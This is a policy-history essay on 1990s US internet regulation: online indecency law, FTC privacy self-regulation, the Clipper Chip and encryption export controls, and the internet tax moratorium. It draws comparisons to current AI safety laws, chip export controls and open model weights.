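The Communications Decency Act, part of the same 1996 law as Section 230, criminalized making indecent material available to minors. "Indecent" covers much more than "obscene", and adults have a constitutional right to see indecent material.

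Large websites turned their pages black to protest the Communications Decency Act. John Perry Barlow, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, responded with "A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace", which denied that governments had any right to rule there. The Clinton administration defended the law in court.

In *Reno v. ACLU*, decided on June 26, 1997, the Supreme Court struck down the indecency provisions for violating the First Amendment but left Section 230 in place. The justices found that Congress had suppressed a large amount of lawful speech between adults to protect children. They also declined to give the government as much latitude to regulate the internet as it has with radio and television. *The Song Remains the Same* (Werbach, 2018) describes the decision as an overwhelming victory for opponents of internet regulation.

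The administration released the Framework five days later. On content, it recommended filters and rating systems that parents could choose to use. The government had spent more than a year defending criminal penalties before it published the Framework, which people now cite as proof of its restraint. Congress tried again in 1998 with the Child Online Protection Act, which targeted commercial websites, and the courts blocked that law too.

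American policy on online speech was light in practice mainly because of the First Amendment. If the government had won *Reno*, many public websites would have had to check their visitors' ages or remove lawful material.

### Public money and the Microsoft case

The government also paid for much of the internet's early development. The Defense Department funded the research network that the internet grew out of. The National Science Foundation supported the later backbone, the main long-distance links, until private companies took it over in the mid-1990s. Public spending continued. The 1996 telecommunications law created a subsidy for internet access in schools and libraries, and in 1998 Congress funded research on a faster "Next Generation Internet" over the objections of members who wanted to stop such spending.

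The largest intervention in the industry itself came in May 1998, when the Justice Department sued Microsoft under antitrust law. Windows ran on more than 90% of personal computers, and the government alleged that Microsoft was illegally tying other products to it, including a web browser that competed with Netscape's. Netscape helped the investigation, and its outside lawyer organized a coalition of technology companies in support of the case. Other internet companies feared that the government would not stop at Microsoft.

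The trial court ruled against Microsoft, and the Justice Department asked the court to split the company in two. After George W. Bush became president in 2001, his administration gave up on a breakup and settled. Werbach argues that the case still mattered, because Microsoft afterwards reined in the practices that had led to the suit. Trying to break up the country's leading software company was not a hands-off policy, though the suit was compatible with forbearance, since antitrust law was already a century old and applied to every industry.

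### Testing the usual account

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, is a leading defender of the light-touch account. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, he says that bipartisan decisions in the 1990s let digital technology be "born free" instead of in a "regulatory cage". The R Street Institute calls this approach permissionless innovation, meaning that people can release a new product without prior approval and anyone who wants to stop them has to show why. People often shorten such accounts to three claims: that there were no rules, that the private sector led, and that the two parties agreed.

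American internet policy in the 1990s included rules, and Thierer does not claim otherwise. He lists the Telecommunications Act of 1996 among the laws through which Congress shaped national policy. That act required local telephone companies to connect with their competitors and contained the indecency ban.

Thierer's narrower claim, that new services did not need prior approval, holds up well for websites. Werbach, who helped draft the Framework while working at the FCC, disputes that government mostly stayed away, but some of his own examples support Thierer on this point. PayPal, Skype and YouTube all started in the following years under legal uncertainty, and he thinks none would have done as well if it had waited for clear approval. Existing law still applied to companies that started without permission. Werbach describes how Napster, a music-sharing service, grew extremely fast until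 the courts found it liable for contributing to copyright infringement.

Private leadership describes online commerce and technical standards well, but not the network's origins, and the Framework acknowledged that government had financed the early work. Companies also asked for federal help when it suited them. Online sellers supported a 1998 law that stopped states from singling out the internet for taxes, and Netscape wanted protection from Microsoft. Werbach takes this as a sign that the industry came to see government as a solution. But Netscape was defending its own business, so its support for intervention is weak evidence that the intervention was good policy.

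The R Street Institute says that a Republican Congress generally endorsed the Clinton administration's approach, which is about half right. Congress did endorse it on online commerce, but many members resisted the administration's efforts to limit strong encryption products, and the two sides also disagreed about subsidies. Chris Cox, the Republican co-author of Section 230, attacked the school internet program in 1998 as a $2.5 billion tax and, as Werbach recounts, said it would draw the internet into "the vast web of the Federal Computer Commission". Even when the parties agreed, they did not always favor restraint, since large majorities of both voted for the act that contained the indecency ban.

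Accounts that begin with the Framework also start too late. Netscape sold shares to the public in 1995, and Amazon, eBay and Yahoo were also in business before the administration published the Framework. It may have reassured investors, but it cannot explain how these companies got started. The FCC's telephone rules did come early enough to have helped.

American policy was light toward companies that offered services over the internet. They needed no license, paid no access charges, took on few new duties and had little liability for what their users posted. Policy was strict toward the telephone companies that carried those services. The administration also wanted more legal control over copyright and encryption than existed before, and Congress imposed criminal penalties for indecent speech but lost in court. Anyone who wants to repeat the policy has to decide whether it included strict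 regulation of the telephone companies that the rest of the industry depended on.

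## What came of industry self-regulation of online privacy?

The 1997 Framework asked companies to protect privacy by writing their own rules and warned that the government would reconsider if self-regulation failed. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, then surveyed websites to see whether it was working, while legislation remained an option. Of all 1990s internet policy, this approach most resembles today's voluntary AI safety commitments.

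### The 1998 survey and the deadline

The FTC measured websites against four "fair information" principles, which government agencies in the United States, Canada and Europe had developed since 1973:

- Notice: a company tells people what information it collects and how it uses it.
- Choice: people can refuse uses beyond the one they gave the information for.
- Access: people can see what the company holds about them and correct it.
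- Security: the company protects the information from unauthorized use.

In March 1998 forty FTC employees examined 1,402 commercial sites. That June, Landesberg, Levin and colleagues reported that 92% of the 674 sites in the main sample collected personal information, but only 14% posted any notice about it and 2% posted a full privacy policy. Even a link reading "Click here to be on our mailing list" counted as a notice. Of the 111 most popular sites, 71% posted some notice. Landesberg and colleagues thought this higher rate might be partly because the owners of those sites, unlike the others, knew the FTC would check them.

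The survey also covered 212 children's sites. Of these, 89% collected personal information from children, and about 1% obtained a parent's permission first. One site asked children whether they had received stocks or savings bonds as gifts and whether their parents owned mutual funds.

The FTC asked for a children's law immediately, and President Clinton signed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) four months later. It applies to sites aimed at children under 13 and to sites that knowingly collect information from them. These sites must notify parents and get verifiable consent before collecting a child's information. COPPA also left room for self-regulation through a safe harbor. An industry group can write its own guidelines, and if the FTC approves them, the group can discipline participating companies in place of a formal FTC investigation.

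For adults, the FTC gave industry more time. In *Consumer Privacy on the World Wide Web* (1998), FTC chairman Robert Pitofsky told a House subcommittee that new government authority would be "appropriate and necessary" unless industry had broad and effective programs "by the end of this year". He also presented a model law that would have applied the four principles to all consumer-oriented commercial sites, with a safe harbor like COPPA's.

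### Privacy seals

Industry relied mainly on seal programs to enforce its rules. A company paid to display a logo on its site, agreed to follow a privacy code and accepted monitoring. TRUSTe, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation and an industry consortium had founded, launched the first program in June 1997. The Council of Better Business Bureaus followed in March 1999 with BBBOnLine, which charged between $150 and $3,000 a year depending on a company's sales.

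*Self-Regulation and Privacy Online* (Landesberg and Mazzarella, 1999) describes how the seal programs monitored companies. TRUSTe planted traceable entries in companies' databases to check whether the companies honored removal requests. It could call in an outside auditor if it suspected a violation, and it could refer complaints to the FTC. BBBOnLine could suspend or revoke a company's seal.

The seal programs had real enforcement tools, but these worked only on companies that had chosen to join, and a company with bad practices had little reason to join. By 2000 TRUSTe had licensed more than 1,200 sites and BBBOnLine more than 450. That year FTC staff found a seal on 45% of the most popular sites but only 8% of a random sample of busy sites. Only about half of the sites with seals met all four principles, according to the FTC's *Privacy Online* (2000).

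### The surveys of 1999 and 2000

1998 ended without a request for a general privacy law. Mary Culnan, a Georgetown University professor, ran the next surveys with money from the Online Privacy Alliance, TRUSTe, BBBOnLine and other business interests, as Chalmers reported at the time. The FTC ran its own survey again in early 2000.

| Survey | Sites | Any notice | Full privacy policy | All four principles |
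|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998, general sample | 674 | 14% | 2% | Not comparable |
| 1999, busy sites | 361 | 66% | 44% | 10% |
| 2000, busy sites | 335 | 88% | 62% | 20% |
| 1998, most popular | 111 | 71% | 44% | Not comparable |
| 1999, most popular | 100 | 93% | 81% | 22% |
| 2000, most popular | 91 | 100% | 97% | 42% |

The rise from 14% to 66% overstates the progress, because the FTC drew its 1998 sample from a business registry that included little-visited sites, while Culnan drew hers from the 7,500 busiest servers. Among the most popular sites, which are a fairer comparison, the share with any notice rose from 71% to 100% in two years.

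The last column has the opposite problem, because the FTC used a stricter test for notice and choice in 2000 than Culnan had in 1999. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle*, Swindle, who supported self-regulation, rightly called the majority's direct comparison misleading. He pointed out that the 2000 figures would have been 25% and 57% on the closest comparable basis. By that measure, the most popular sites had improved from 22% to 57% in a single year.

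But even the stricter test was lenient. A site got credit for access if it let people update an email address, and for security if it made a single statement about it. Industry funding does not seem to have made the 1999 results look good, since Culnan found that nine out of ten sites fell short. Still, the advocacy group Privacy Rights Clearinghouse objected in *The Emperor's New Clothes* (1999) to her "easy grading", which she had acknowledged herself.

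A larger weakness is that all three surveys recorded what companies said about their practices, and nobody checked what they did. The FTC had mostly counted privacy notices, and self-regulation mostly produced more of them. Many of the policies were also hard to follow. One company told customers to contact it if they wanted its emails and also if they did not, and promised only to do its best. In 2000, 78% of the most popular sites let other companies, mostly advertising networks, place tracking files called cookies on visitors' computers, and only about half of those sites disclosed it.

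### A divided recommendation

In May 2000 the FTC voted 3–2 to ask Congress for a law applying all four principles to consumer-oriented commercial sites. The majority concluded that self-regulation could not make the rest of the market follow the industry leaders' standards.

The FTC also generally lacked the power to require companies to have a privacy policy. If a company posted one and broke it, the FTC could take action against the company for deceiving consumers, and it had already done so in several cases. Posting a policy therefore made a company's voluntary promises enforceable by the government, which was a real achievement of self-regulation, but it also gave cautious companies a reason to promise as little as possible.

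Swindle objected that the majority had not estimated what a law would cost. COPPA's rules had taken effect in April, and the press was already reporting that small sites had stopped serving children. One lawyer put the cost to her clients at $60,000 to $100,000 a year. Swindle also thought the majority had set an impossible standard, because no industry has ever gotten every member to follow its code. He believed consumers who cared about privacy could choose sites that protected it.

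His point about costs was strong, but his alternative would work only if consumers could compare policies that even FTC staff had struggled to understand.

Commissioner Thomas Leary took a middle position in *The Federal Trade Commission's May 2000 Report To Congress on Online Privacy* (2000). He doubted that the survey proved a market failure, because it counted the policies companies had posted but didn't measure how they affected consumers. But he noted that people cannot retrieve personal information once it has spread, so the market might correct mistakes too late. He wanted Congress to require clear notices and leave most of the rest to competition. He also wanted the same rule for offline businesses, since a local bookstore could learn as much about its customers' reading as an online one.

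### The change of course in 2001

Congress had not passed the law when Timothy Muris became FTC chairman in 2001. That October, in *Remarks at The Privacy 2001 Conference*, Muris (2001) acknowledged good arguments for online privacy legislation but said it was "too soon" to conclude that anyone could write a workable law. His main example of the difficulty was the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, under which banks had just sent customers what he called "a blizzard of barely comprehensible privacy notices". He promised 50% more resources for privacy, stricter enforcement of posted policies and a national do-not-call list for telemarketing.

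Muris also praised industry for going from 2% of sites with some form of privacy notice in 1998 to virtually all of the most popular sites in 2000. But the 2% was the share of ordinary sites that had a full privacy policy in 1998. Among the most popular sites, that share was already 44%.

Commissioner Sheila Anthony supported the extra enforcement but not dropping the request for a law. She wrote in *Statement of Commissioner Sheila Anthony on the Commission's Privacy Agenda* (2001) that the private sector as a whole "continues to fail to effectively self regulate". Government Technology's *FTC Chief's New Privacy Agenda Attacked* reported other critics' argument that, without a law, companies that already followed fair practices would be at a disadvantage.

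Congress has never passed a general privacy law. Federal privacy laws cover particular groups and industries, such as children and banking, and some states have gone further. Built In cites Illinois's 2008 biometric privacy law and California's 2018 consumer privacy law as precedents for what states are now doing on AI.

Self-regulation of privacy therefore had some success, mostly in getting large companies to disclose their practices. The FTC's threat of legislation probably helped, since disclosure rose quickly while the agency was tracking it and warning companies. But companies also had commercial reasons to reassure customers, so it is hard to know how much of the rise the threat caused.

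### From Seoul to state law

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leading AI developers promised to publish frontier safety frameworks. Each company wrote its own framework, just as companies had written their own privacy policies.

States began turning the practice into law sixteen months later. In September 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which requires large developers to publish frameworks explaining how they plan to reduce catastrophic risks. The law also requires them to report certain safety incidents and protects employees who raise concerns (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). It has been in force since January 2026.

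Much of California's AI safety law requires what major companies already claimed to do, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. This answers the 2001 complaint about careful companies, because rivals of similar size now have the same duties. But *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened the bill after industry lobbying and dropped liability provisions.

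New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. All developers of such models must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also register with the state and publish a framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A similar law in Illinois also starts in 2027.

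New York is still building the means to enforce its law. Governor Kathy Hochul announced the new AI oversight office's first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The office opened registration on November 10, and a week later the state attorney general announced an enforcement unit.

California has more experience, not all of it encouraging. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI fell outside that law, SB 53. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed further laws that set standards for independent audits of AI. He called them the first of their kind in the country, according to *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* (CBS News, 2026).

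### How the two cases differ

In 1998, anyone could open a website and look for a privacy notice, so forty employees of a federal agency could count the notices in two weeks. Outsiders have a much harder time telling whether an AI developer ran the tests it promised, and the Seoul commitments gave no government agency the job of checking. The state laws help by requiring incident reports, but New York exempts those reports from its public records law, so outsiders will not be able to count them.

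The FTC set a public deadline for industry, but missing it had no automatic consequence. The agency could only recommend a law, and it did so a year and a half after the deadline, when it was about to get a new chairman. The AI developers that made commitments in Seoul were due to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, but governments set no penalty for missing that date. SB 53 and the RAISE Act, by contrast, do not depend on anyone later deciding that self-regulation has failed.

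States could pass general privacy laws, and several legislatures were considering bills in 2000, but California did not enact its consumer privacy law until 18 years after the FTC's recommendation. States moved much faster on frontier AI, although federal bills could now displace their laws. Even OpenAI has proposed that Congress put the states' requirements into federal law before preempting state laws, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

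The argument for leaving the details to companies is still that the technology changes faster than legislators can write rules. The FTC gave that reason in 1998, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) gives it in support of mandatory transparency. Voluntary frameworks also gave the states a working practice to copy. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws, in which companies design their own safeguards and the government checks their claims.

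Self-regulation should be easier to organize among a few frontier AI developers than among thousands of websites, but partial success would be less useful in AI than in online privacy. When 45% of popular websites had a privacy seal, visitors to those sites could be somewhat better off whatever the other 55% did. If most AI developers test whether their models can help someone make biological weapons and one does not, people who have never used that company's model are still at risk.

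## What happened when the government tried to control encryption early?

The Clinton administration let websites write their own privacy rules, but it wanted much more control over encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the twentieth century, governments had this technology largely to themselves. In 1976 the researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method that let people who had never met send each other secret messages. By the early 1990s companies were building encryption into ordinary products. The administration offered them a cipher whose keys the government would hold, and it used export rules to discourage them from selling strong alternatives. By early 2000 it had abandoned the cipher and most of the export rules.

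### The Clipper Chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt calls on an ordinary telephone. Officials feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. In a classified report that year, the FBI warned that unregulated encryption would create "an electronic sanctuary for conducting criminal activities", according to Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control*. The FBI wanted to prohibit any encryption that police could not decode in real time.

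The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, hurriedly drew up an alternative. The government persuaded AT&T to switch to it, partly by agreeing to buy a significant number of the devices. Matt Blaze, who was a researcher at AT&T at the time, recounts this in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011).

The White House announced this alternative, the Clipper Chip, on April 16, 1993, as a voluntary program. The system, known as key escrow, had four steps:

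1. The chip encrypted each call with a secret NSA cipher, using a new key for that call.
2. It also transmitted an access field, which contained the chip's serial number and a locked copy of the call's key. Only a second key, unique to that chip, could unlock the copy.
3. The government kept each chip's unique key in two parts. The Treasury Department held one, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, held the other.
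4. Police with legal authority for a wiretap, normally a court order, intercepted the call and gave the serial number to both agencies. The two parts together unlocked the call's key, and police could then listen.

According to the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993), neither agency could decode a call alone, and police gained no new authority to listen to calls. The Attorney General planned to buy several thousand devices, and officials hoped that government purchases would make the chip a standard.

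Critics asked why a criminal would choose encryption that the government had announced it could read. NIST asked for public comments and received 320, two of them favorable. In a CNN/Time poll in March 1994, 80% of Americans opposed the chip. The comment counts and the poll result come from *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history by supporters of strong encryption.

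In 1994 Blaze found that users could use the NSA's strong cipher without giving the government access to their calls. A Clipper device was supposed to refuse any call without a valid access field, but it tested validity with a checksum that had only 65,536 possible values. By trial and error, a modified device could find a field that passed the test but was useless to police. The flaw did not help outsiders listen to anyone's calls.

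NIST (1994) replied that key escrow had still met its basic goal, and that no other technology gave users strong security while preserving lawful wiretaps. The people police most wanted to wiretap had the strongest reason to modify their phones, so this defense was reasonable mainly for ordinary customers, who had no reason to.

Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed even without his discovery. Clipper required special hardware at a time when software could increasingly encrypt messages for almost nothing. AT&T's device cost more than $1,000, and no other company released a full product based on the system. By January 1995 an industry analyst was calling the chip dead.

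The administration then proposed software versions, in which approved private companies would hold the keys. It was still promoting recoverable keys in the 1997 Framework.

### Export controls

No law stopped Americans from making or using strong encryption in the United States, so the government's main leverage was over exports. Until late 1996 it classified encryption products as munitions, and companies needed a State Department license to sell them abroad. The department usually refused a license if the product's key was longer than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try, so a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possibilities as a 40-bit one.

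Some large companies made a version with strong encryption for Americans and a weaker one for foreigners. Others couldn't afford to make two versions and sold the weaker one to everybody, so the export rule also reduced security in the United States.

The government counted posting encryption software on the internet as an export. After a free encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) spread overseas, customs officials investigated its author, Philip Zimmermann, for about three years. Prosecutors then dropped the case without explanation. When an engineer named Phil Karn asked to export a cryptography textbook, officials told him he could export the book but not a disk containing the same code.

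Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 for the right to publish an encryption program he had written. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code is speech. She later held that the licensing rules violated the First Amendment because officials had no deadline for deciding on a license and applicants could not ask a court to review a refusal. The government then moved encryption to a different set of rules. She struck those down too, but the government won a stay while it appealed.

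A Ninth Circuit panel agreed with her in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* in 1999. The court then withdrew that opinion so a larger group of judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. Bernstein's case is therefore a weaker precedent than people often suggest. Karn had lost a similar suit in Washington, where the judge called his constitutional claims "meritless".

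Congress had asked the National Research Council to study the question. In 1996, the council recommended that no law bar any form of encryption within the United States, and that the government relax export controls gradually without eliminating them. It also found that people could debate the policy properly without classified information, which weakened the argument that outsiders should trust the NSA's judgment.

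The government relaxed the controls in stages:

| Date | Rule for most commercial encryption |
|---|---|
| Before late 1996 | A munition under the State Department, with a usual limit of 40 bits |
| October–November 1996 | Moves to the Commerce Department; 56 bits for companies that promise to develop key recovery |
| September 1998 | 56 bits without a license or a key recovery plan |
| January 2000 | Any key length for most non-government buyers, with an exemption for publicly available source code |

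In 1996, the administration used export licenses to promote key escrow. Licenses for 56-bit encryption products lasted six months, and a company that made no progress on key recovery could lose its license. More than fifty companies joined an alliance to develop key recovery, but some probably joined mainly to get permission to export. Jim Bidzos, whose encryption company was a founding member, publicly attacked key recovery less than a year later.

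### What the controls cost

In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington research group, predicted that export controls would cost the American economy between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years. The wide range suggests the estimate was speculative, and the government lifted most of the controls before anyone could test it. A federal advisory committee gave more concrete evidence that year when it reported that many business customers would not consider software without strong encryption, and that companies in Germany, Switzerland, Canada, Russia and Israel had benefited from the American restrictions.

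The American internet industry still grew despite the controls. Kehl and colleagues credit the victory of strong encryption with helping to start the internet economy, and note that Amazon, eBay and PayPal began in the five years after Clipper failed. But export controls were in force for most of that time, and these companies could already use strong encryption with their American customers. Their early success is therefore better evidence for leaving domestic encryption unrestricted than for lifting the export limits.

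The export rules also caused a security problem fifteen years after the government relaxed them. Web browsers and servers of the 1990s supported weak "export-grade" encryption so that they could communicate with products sold abroad, and many engineers never removed it. In 2015 researchers published two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, in which someone who controls part of a network tricks a browser and a website into using the weak encryption and then breaks it.

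*A Messy State of the Union*, by Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, tested popular open-source versions of TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic, and described an attack called FREAK. The attack exploited 512-bit RSA keys, which are weak because RSA needs much longer keys than the ciphers above. According to Threatpost, 37% of servers still accepted these keys in March 2015, and an attacker could break one for about $100. The attack also needed a vulnerable browser, so the share of connections at risk was smaller.

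*Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, by Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, described Logjam, an attack on the method that Diffie and Hellman published in 1976, in which both sides rely on a large shared number. The researchers found that 82% of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit number. After a week of computation on that number, they could break an individual connection in about a minute, which exposed 7% of the secure sites among the million most popular.

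Engineers share the blame for leaving obsolete code in place for so long, but that code existed because of the export rules. This is an awkward case for Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to reverse, because the technical effects remained after the government reversed its decision. A sunset clause on the export rules would not have removed the weak ciphers from anyone's server.

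### Was the policy premature?

Diffie told Congress in May 1993 that the Clipper proposal was "at best premature". It was early in the sense that few consumers had ever used encryption, but late if officials wanted to keep strong encryption from spreading. Diffie and Hellman had published their method 17 years earlier, PGP had been available for two years, and an industry survey would soon count 143 foreign encryption products on the market. Waiting would have made the spread harder to prevent, because by 1999 more than 500 foreign companies were making or distributing encryption products.

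The chip's design can fairly be called premature, because the government committed to expensive hardware and a secret cipher just as cheap software was about to make both unattractive. But this does not seem to have been the main problem, since later proposals dropped the chip and the cipher, let private companies hold the keys, and still failed.

In 1997, a group of experts that included Diffie and Blaze explained why a redesign would not be enough. Adding key recovery to any large system would make it less secure and more expensive, and doing so at that scale was far beyond what engineers then knew how to do. Engineers might have learned eventually, but a collection of other people's keys would attract thieves no matter when it was built.

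To find out why the administration gave up, Jarvis and Martin interviewed 11 people involved in the debate, including former officials, company executives and activists. They conclude that the decisive factor was the industry's argument that foreign customers would buy from someone else if American products came with keys for the American government. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption, called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". The argument grew stronger in 1997, when the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, declined to endorse key escrow and the European Commission rejected it.

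These are a few people's memories of events more than twenty years earlier, and many of them had reputations to defend. A former NSA technical director disagreed and thought court rulings and public anger over privacy had mattered most. Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief lawyer when Clipper began, accepted that the market argument worked but said nobody had examined it closely. He suggested that a company selling in Turkey could have left the keys there, under the control of Turkish courts.

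That might have satisfied some foreign governments, but it would not have helped the FBI much with foreign products used in the United States. The administration probably stopped mainly because foreign alternatives existed, and security problems kept any new version of key escrow from saving the policy. The government's early action seems to have mattered less than either of these.

### The case for police access

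Police had a serious argument that encryption threatened to make wiretap orders, which courts had long been able to issue, useless even though no legislature had decided to abolish them. Key escrow was meant to keep the existing balance between privacy and police access, and it added a protection by requiring two separate agencies to cooperate before a message could be unlocked.

In 1994 Congress passed a narrower measure, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, which required telephone companies to keep their networks open to lawful wiretaps as they converted to digital equipment. In a compromise with privacy groups, the law did not make the companies responsible for decrypting communications that customers had encrypted themselves. Controlling a few telephone companies was much more practical than controlling software that anyone could write.

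The early evidence suggests that police managed without escrow. Blaze cites the 2010 federal wiretap report, which recorded 3,194 wiretaps. Investigators encountered encryption in six, and it never prevented them from getting evidence. Police could often get messages in other ways, such as from the computers at either end of a conversation. But the count leaves out cases in which police never sought a wiretap because they expected encryption to defeat it, and it predates Apple's 2014 decision to encrypt iPhones by default. Baker said in 2021 that the NSA's warnings were right and that the public was only beginning to see the harm from criminals using unbreakable encryption.

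Export controls may also have worked better for intelligence agencies than critics acknowledge. They were meant partly to delay strong encryption abroad, and many foreign customers did receive weak products for years. It is hard to judge from public evidence how much useful intelligence this produced.

### AI chips

In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, compares the Clipper Chip to proposals to build controls into its products. The company argues that a government access point in hardware would create a weakness that hackers could exploit and would undermine trust in American technology.

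The main bill in this dispute is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced in May 2025. It would require a way to verify the location of advanced AI chips after export, to catch smuggling to China. One method locates a chip to within about 50 miles by timing its response to a signal.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, argues that the comparison with Clipper fails for three reasons. Location checks could run as a software update, they would not reveal what a chip is computing, and companies, rather than a secret government program, would control the process. The second reason is the strongest, because Clipper's purpose was to let the government read private communications. The other two are less persuasive, because the later escrow proposals also used software and private companies. The Action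 Fund also overstates its case when it says that the bill forbids kill switches, since it quotes only text stating that the bill does not require them.

The dispute over feasibility also resembles the 1990s. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The companies that opposed Clipper also had a commercial interest, but independent experts had published detailed reasons to think those companies were right. Independent experts should examine the chip makers' objections too.

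By early December 2026, the Chip Security Act was one of three chip measures that congressional leaders planned to attach to the annual defense bill. Another would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal 2026). A sales ban is closer to the old encryption export rules than to Clipper. The most important difference from those rules is that advanced chips are harder for foreigners to replace than encryption software was. A programmer abroad could write good encryption software or copy it from a disk. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, made more than 90% of the world's advanced chips as of 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

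Some chips still get past the controls, and the Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 of them to China in 2024. But chips have to be smuggled in quantity, whereas one leaked copy of PGP could be copied for users all over the world. Chip controls can therefore be useful even if some chips get through. The encryption case is a better warning about the longer term, because restrictions on chips also give foreign companies a reason to develop their own and a protected market for them, as earlier restrictions did for encryption software.

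### Open model weights

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Once a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable computers can copy and run the model, and the developer cannot recall it. In this respect, open weights are much more like PGP than like chips. An export rule on weights that were already public would be about as hard to enforce as the rules on encryption code were. The January 2000 exemption for public source code is a natural precedent for exempting public weights too.

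The comparison between encryption and AI is weaker before a model's weights are published. Zimmermann could write PGP himself, but only a limited number of companies have the computing power to train a frontier model, so a government could realistically set conditions on a first release. American restrictions would still achieve little if equally capable weights were available from another country.

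The legal argument may not apply to AI models either. Patel protected source code as speech, and programmers do read code to learn each other's ideas. Nobody can read billions of model weights that way, so a court could accept her reasoning about encryption and still allow the government to restrict model weights.

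## How did a three-year ban on internet taxes become permanent?

In October 1998, Congress passed a three-year ban on new state and local taxes on internet access. It renewed the ban eight times and made it permanent in 2016. Supporters of a pause on state AI laws often cite the ban as a model. Its history is also a test of whether a sunset clause keeps a policy easy to reverse.

### What the act banned

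Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, the authors of Section 230, also sponsored the Internet Tax Freedom Act. It covered three kinds of state and local tax:

- taxes on internet access, such as a sales tax on the monthly bill from an internet provider;
- multiple taxes, where two states tax the same online transaction and give no credit for what the buyer has already paid;
- discriminatory taxes, which treat an online purchase worse than a similar one offline. A state cannot tax a book at a higher rate because the customer ordered it from the shop's website.

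Congress wanted to prevent a patchwork of internet taxes that would slow the growth of online business, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act and Federal Preemption* (2021). The worry was reasonable, because estimates of the number of state and local tax jurisdictions range from 7,600 to 14,500. A "grandfather clause" let 13 states that already taxed internet access keep doing so.

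The act left states free to charge ordinary sales tax on online purchases, but much online shopping in those years went untaxed because of an earlier Supreme Court ruling. *Quill Corp. v. North Dakota* (1992) held that a state could make a retailer collect the tax only if the retailer had a physical presence there. An Ohio customer who ordered a lamp from a company with premises only in Oregon was supposed to send the tax to Ohio herself, and few people did. The Court abandoned the physical-presence rule in *South Dakota v. Wayfair* (2018), so, without any change to the act, states could require out-of-state retailers to collect the tax.

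### Eight renewals

The Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* traces the extensions:

| Congress acts | Ban runs until | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| October 1998 | October 2001 | States with existing access taxes keep them |
| November 2001 | November 1, 2003 | None |
| 2004 | November 1, 2007 | Ban covers DSL but not internet phone calls |
| 2007 | November 1, 2014 | States that have repealed their taxes lose the exemption |
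| September 2014 to December 2015 | October 1, 2016, after five short extensions | None |
| February 2016 | No end date | Exemption for older taxes ends June 30, 2020 |

The ban lapsed for several weeks in 2001 before Congress renewed it. It lapsed again on November 1, 2003 (Noto 2005, *Internet Taxation*), and Congress took more than a year to restore it. The House had approved a permanent ban by voice vote that September, but the Senate was divided, partly over DSL, a high-speed internet service carried over telephone wires that some states taxed as a phone service.

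Senator Lamar Alexander, whose home state of Tennessee was taxing internet access, asked the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) how much the states stood to lose. CBO (2003) estimated that lost DSL taxes would total at least $40 million in 2004. It warned that further losses "could grow to be large" if phone calls and films moved online and providers included them free with internet access. The 2004 compromise extended the ban to DSL, as its supporters wanted, but let states keep taxing internet phone calls.

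The House again passed a permanent ban by voice vote in 2014, and did so once more on June 9, 2015. Some senators, led by Dick Durbin of Illinois, wanted to pair the ban with a bill that would let states tax sales by out-of-state retailers. While they held out, Congress extended the temporary ban through spending bills, once for only 11 days.

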